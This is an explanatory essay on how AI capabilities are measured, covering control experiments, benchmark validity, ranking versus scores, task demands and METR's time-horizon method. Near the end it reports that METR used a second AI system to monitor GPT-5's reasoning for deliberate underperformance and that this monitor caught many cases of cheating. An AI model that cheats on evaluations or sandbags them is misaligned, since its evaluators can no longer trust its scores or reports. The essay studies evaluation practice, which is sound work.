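Mitchell thinks the principle about control experiments is perhaps the most important, and says AI researchers largely ignore it. She told Quanta Magazine about a system that seemed to reason well about diagrams in scientific papers. It could still answer the questions when testers removed the diagrams, because the wording was associated with the right answers.

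### Babies, puppets and a bouncing circle

A long dispute about infants shows how hard it can be to design a good control. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed babies as young as six months a puppet show in which the characters were wooden shapes with googly eyes. A circle tried to climb a hill and kept sliding back. In one scene a triangle pushed it to the top, and in another a square pushed it down. When offered the triangle and the square, nearly all the babies reached for the triangle, which had helped. They showed no clear preference in control experiments that tested, for example, whether they liked upward motion. Hamlin's team concluded that infants prefer those who help others.

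In 2012 Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top with the triangle's help, but never in the scene with the square. They made new versions in which it bounced only after being helped, only after being hindered, or both times. The babies preferred the puppet from the scene where the circle bounced, and they split evenly when it bounced in both.

Hamlin answered in 2015 with experiments suggesting that small differences in Scarf's puppet show had kept the babies from seeing that the circle was trying to climb. In 2024, researchers at 37 laboratories repeated the original study with many more infants and found no significant preference for the helper. This is strong evidence against the 2007 conclusion, but it doesn't show that babies can't tell helping from hindering. They may notice the difference and not care which puppet they get.

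Scarf's explanation was worth testing because, unlike Hamlin's, it predicted that babies would choose the hinderer if the circle bounced in that scene. AI researchers could run a series of controls like this much faster. They can give the same question to thousands of identical copies of a model, without memory of earlier trials or boredom affecting the answers. But they also have less time, since language models of this kind have existed for less than 17 years. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends retesting each new model on tasks that earlier AI agents were found unable to do. Tasks they were found able to do need retesting too, because a new model may be worse at a task than the one it replaces.

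### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how benchmark designers deal with construct validity. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences, and 29 experts examined the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, 32% compared results with a human baseline, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

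Many designers were also unclear about what they wanted to measure. About 78% gave a definition, but nearly half of those definitions were for ideas with no agreed meaning, such as harmlessness. At least 27% of the benchmarks relied partly on test items chosen because they were easy to get. Bean and colleagues use the AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, to illustrate the danger. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

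These percentages are approximate. When experts reviewed 46 of the papers twice, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers only conference papers published up to 2024, so it leaves out tests that companies built for themselves. A benchmark can also be valid even if its designers never explained why.

In their review, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of elementary-school word problems, generally valid as a test of school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They object more to treating success on "math problems" as evidence of "logical reasoning". GSM8K's designers wrote that its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logic, so a model could fail because it misread a sentence. Bean and colleagues suggest labelling how much of each skill a problem requires. If a model did badly mainly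 on problems with complicated sentences, that would point to trouble with reading, and its score would understate its logical ability.

### What benchmarks are good at

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts nearly all the standard complaints about benchmarks but points out that the field advanced by competing on them anyway. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes his view that benchmarks are broken but can be fixed. In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which shares its title with a book, Hardt explains the success of benchmarks by distinguishing a model's score from its rank.

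The best evidence comes from image recognition. Researchers used the ImageNet benchmark for nearly a decade, and models that ranked higher on it also tended to rank higher on other image collections. For a harder test, researchers built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web pictures that was similar to ImageNet in size but otherwise as different as possible. They trained the period's important network designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar collections. A benchmark can therefore help identify the better of two models without reliably predicting how often either will be right.

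Language models have made rankings less dependable too. In the ImageNot experiment, every network trained on the same pictures, but companies train language models on different and mostly undisclosed text. A weaker model may rank higher because its training text included more material like the test. Hardt's remedy is to train every model briefly on the same practice examples before the test. This compares the models' potential more fairly, but a customer who won't train the model further may care more about how well it performs without the practice.

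Benchmarks that combine many tasks have another problem, which Hardt compares to the paradoxes of voting. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tasks and B beats A on the other two. If each model's ranks are added up and the lowest total wins, A wins with 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 against B's 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. If a weak model C is then added, and it comes last on the three tasks where A beats B but between B and A on the other two, A's total rises to 3 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 9 while B's stays at 8. B now wins, although neither A nor B has changed.

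A ranking also can't show how much better the winner is. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale for AI ability with equal steps, like the degrees on a thermometer. A rise from 88% to 90% on a test might reflect a trivial improvement or a very large one. People need such a scale to claim that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down, or to know whether the best model is good enough for a job.

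Researchers increasingly use models as judges to grade other models' answers, partly because few people can grade the hardest ones. Hardt reports that these judges favour their own answers. Statistical methods can correct this bias using some answers that people have graded. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best such method helps no more than doubling the number of human-graded answers would.

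### When a test misses an ability

Most of these faults make models look better than they are, but a badly designed test can also make them look worse. Babies under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and the psychologist Jean Piaget took this to mean that they don't know hidden objects still exist. Many later psychologists concluded that these babies do know this but forget the toy or can't coordinate the movements to uncover it.

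Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank reported a similar effect in language models in 2024. Researchers can test a model's grammar by comparing the probabilities it assigns to sentences, as in the BabyLM Challenge, or by asking it which sentence is grammatical. Several fairly small models gave the correct sentence the higher probability but did badly when asked. Answering also requires understanding the instructions and the word "grammatical". Hu and Frank call such extra requirements task demands, and found that they hurt the performance of smaller models more than larger ones. A benchmark that asked the question directly could therefore make grammar look like an ability that only large models have.

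Task demands also explain part of the models' poor results on ConceptARC's pictures, where they sometimes gave the right rule but the wrong grid size. Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 21% required answers in a structured format such as JSON, a way of laying out data for computers. A correct answer with a misplaced bracket scores zero. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the format separately and allowing retries, so that testers can discount formatting errors.

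Repeating a test can reveal abilities that a single attempt misses. Bean and colleagues cite a study by Phuong and colleagues in which the highest scores came from answers that the models rarely produced. The models could do the tasks but were unlikely to succeed on any one try.

METR tries to avoid underestimating models by practising on a small set of tasks before the main test. Its researchers choose the software that lets the model use tools, and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They run the main test on separate tasks, which matters because testers who keep adjusting the setup until the model succeeds may solve part of the problem themselves.

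### Abilities that outgrow the test

METR reports its results in human working time. It pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *β* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so METR calls *h* the model's 50% time horizon. If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 1, for example, the model should succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks. The time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are for people. It does not mean that the model works for 12 hours, and models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

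To estimate *h*, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. In February 2026, METR estimated *h* for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was that wide because the model had solved nearly all of METR's tasks. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

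METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the capabilities models need for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Longer tasks make human comparisons expensive, since a 40-hour task takes a professional a full working week.

Tasks that require judgment are hard to score, however long they are, because no program can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of METR's attempts to test models on such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Rapid progress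 on tasks with checkable answers therefore doesn't guarantee equal progress on tasks that require judgment.

As with Hardt's image benchmarks, the comparison between models is more reliable than the number for each one. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 12 hours into about five or 28. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) also questions the use of human time as a measure of difficulty, and fits a separate curve relating the two. Going from one hour to two may not add as much difficulty as going from ten to 20.

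Real work may differ from the tests by much more than that. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The figures come from different tasks and methods, so the exact ratios mean little. But METR also says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, and that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

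### Why the purpose decides

Whether a 50% success rate is high enough depends on what the reader wants to know. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus complains that METR's charts count 50% success as success. The complaint is fair if the reader wants to hand over work to a model, since nobody would keep an accountant who got half the tax returns wrong. But 50% would be more than enough for a criminal who can try again after every failure.

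A model that can reliably do something harmful, such as break into a power station's computers, is dangerous whether it understands the system or copies a known attack, and however inefficient its method. Contamination still matters, because a model that remembers the solution to a published hacking exercise hasn't shown that it can attack a system it has never seen. Testers can check this by giving it an unfamiliar system, and they don't need to settle whether it is intelligent to do so.

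A dangerous ability that testers miss can do more harm than a false alarm, so a low score needs especially careful checking. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack on each independent attempt. Testers who try 20 times will see no success 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). An attacker who can make 500 attempts, and can tell when one has worked, will succeed more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). A test for dangerous abilities should therefore allow many attempts, good tools and expert help, all of which would be unfair in a comparison with unaided people.

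The model might also fail on purpose. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release, it had another AI system check the model's reasoning for signs of this. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and that the same check caught many cases of cheating. Without such a check, the score could have been too low or too high.

Someone who wants to rely on a model in new conditions has more reason to care about its method. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its overall success rate was near 50%, but the outcome was practically certain for most of the tasks. A user who could tell which tasks the model would succeed on could trust it with many of them. Knowing how the model solves tasks is one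 way to tell, because a model that takes a shortcut will fail when the shortcut no longer works, however many times it has succeeded before.

An employer also has to consider the rest of the job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training as radiologists because he expected AI to do their work within about five years. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that there is now a shortage of radiologists, although AI systems beat doctors on benchmarks for reading scans. She argues that a job is more open-ended than a series of well-defined tasks, so succeeding at each task isn't the same as doing the job. A hospital choosing software to read scans should test it on scans from its own machines and patients, and on the cases its radiologists find hardest, and see how it handles blurred scans and missing patient records.
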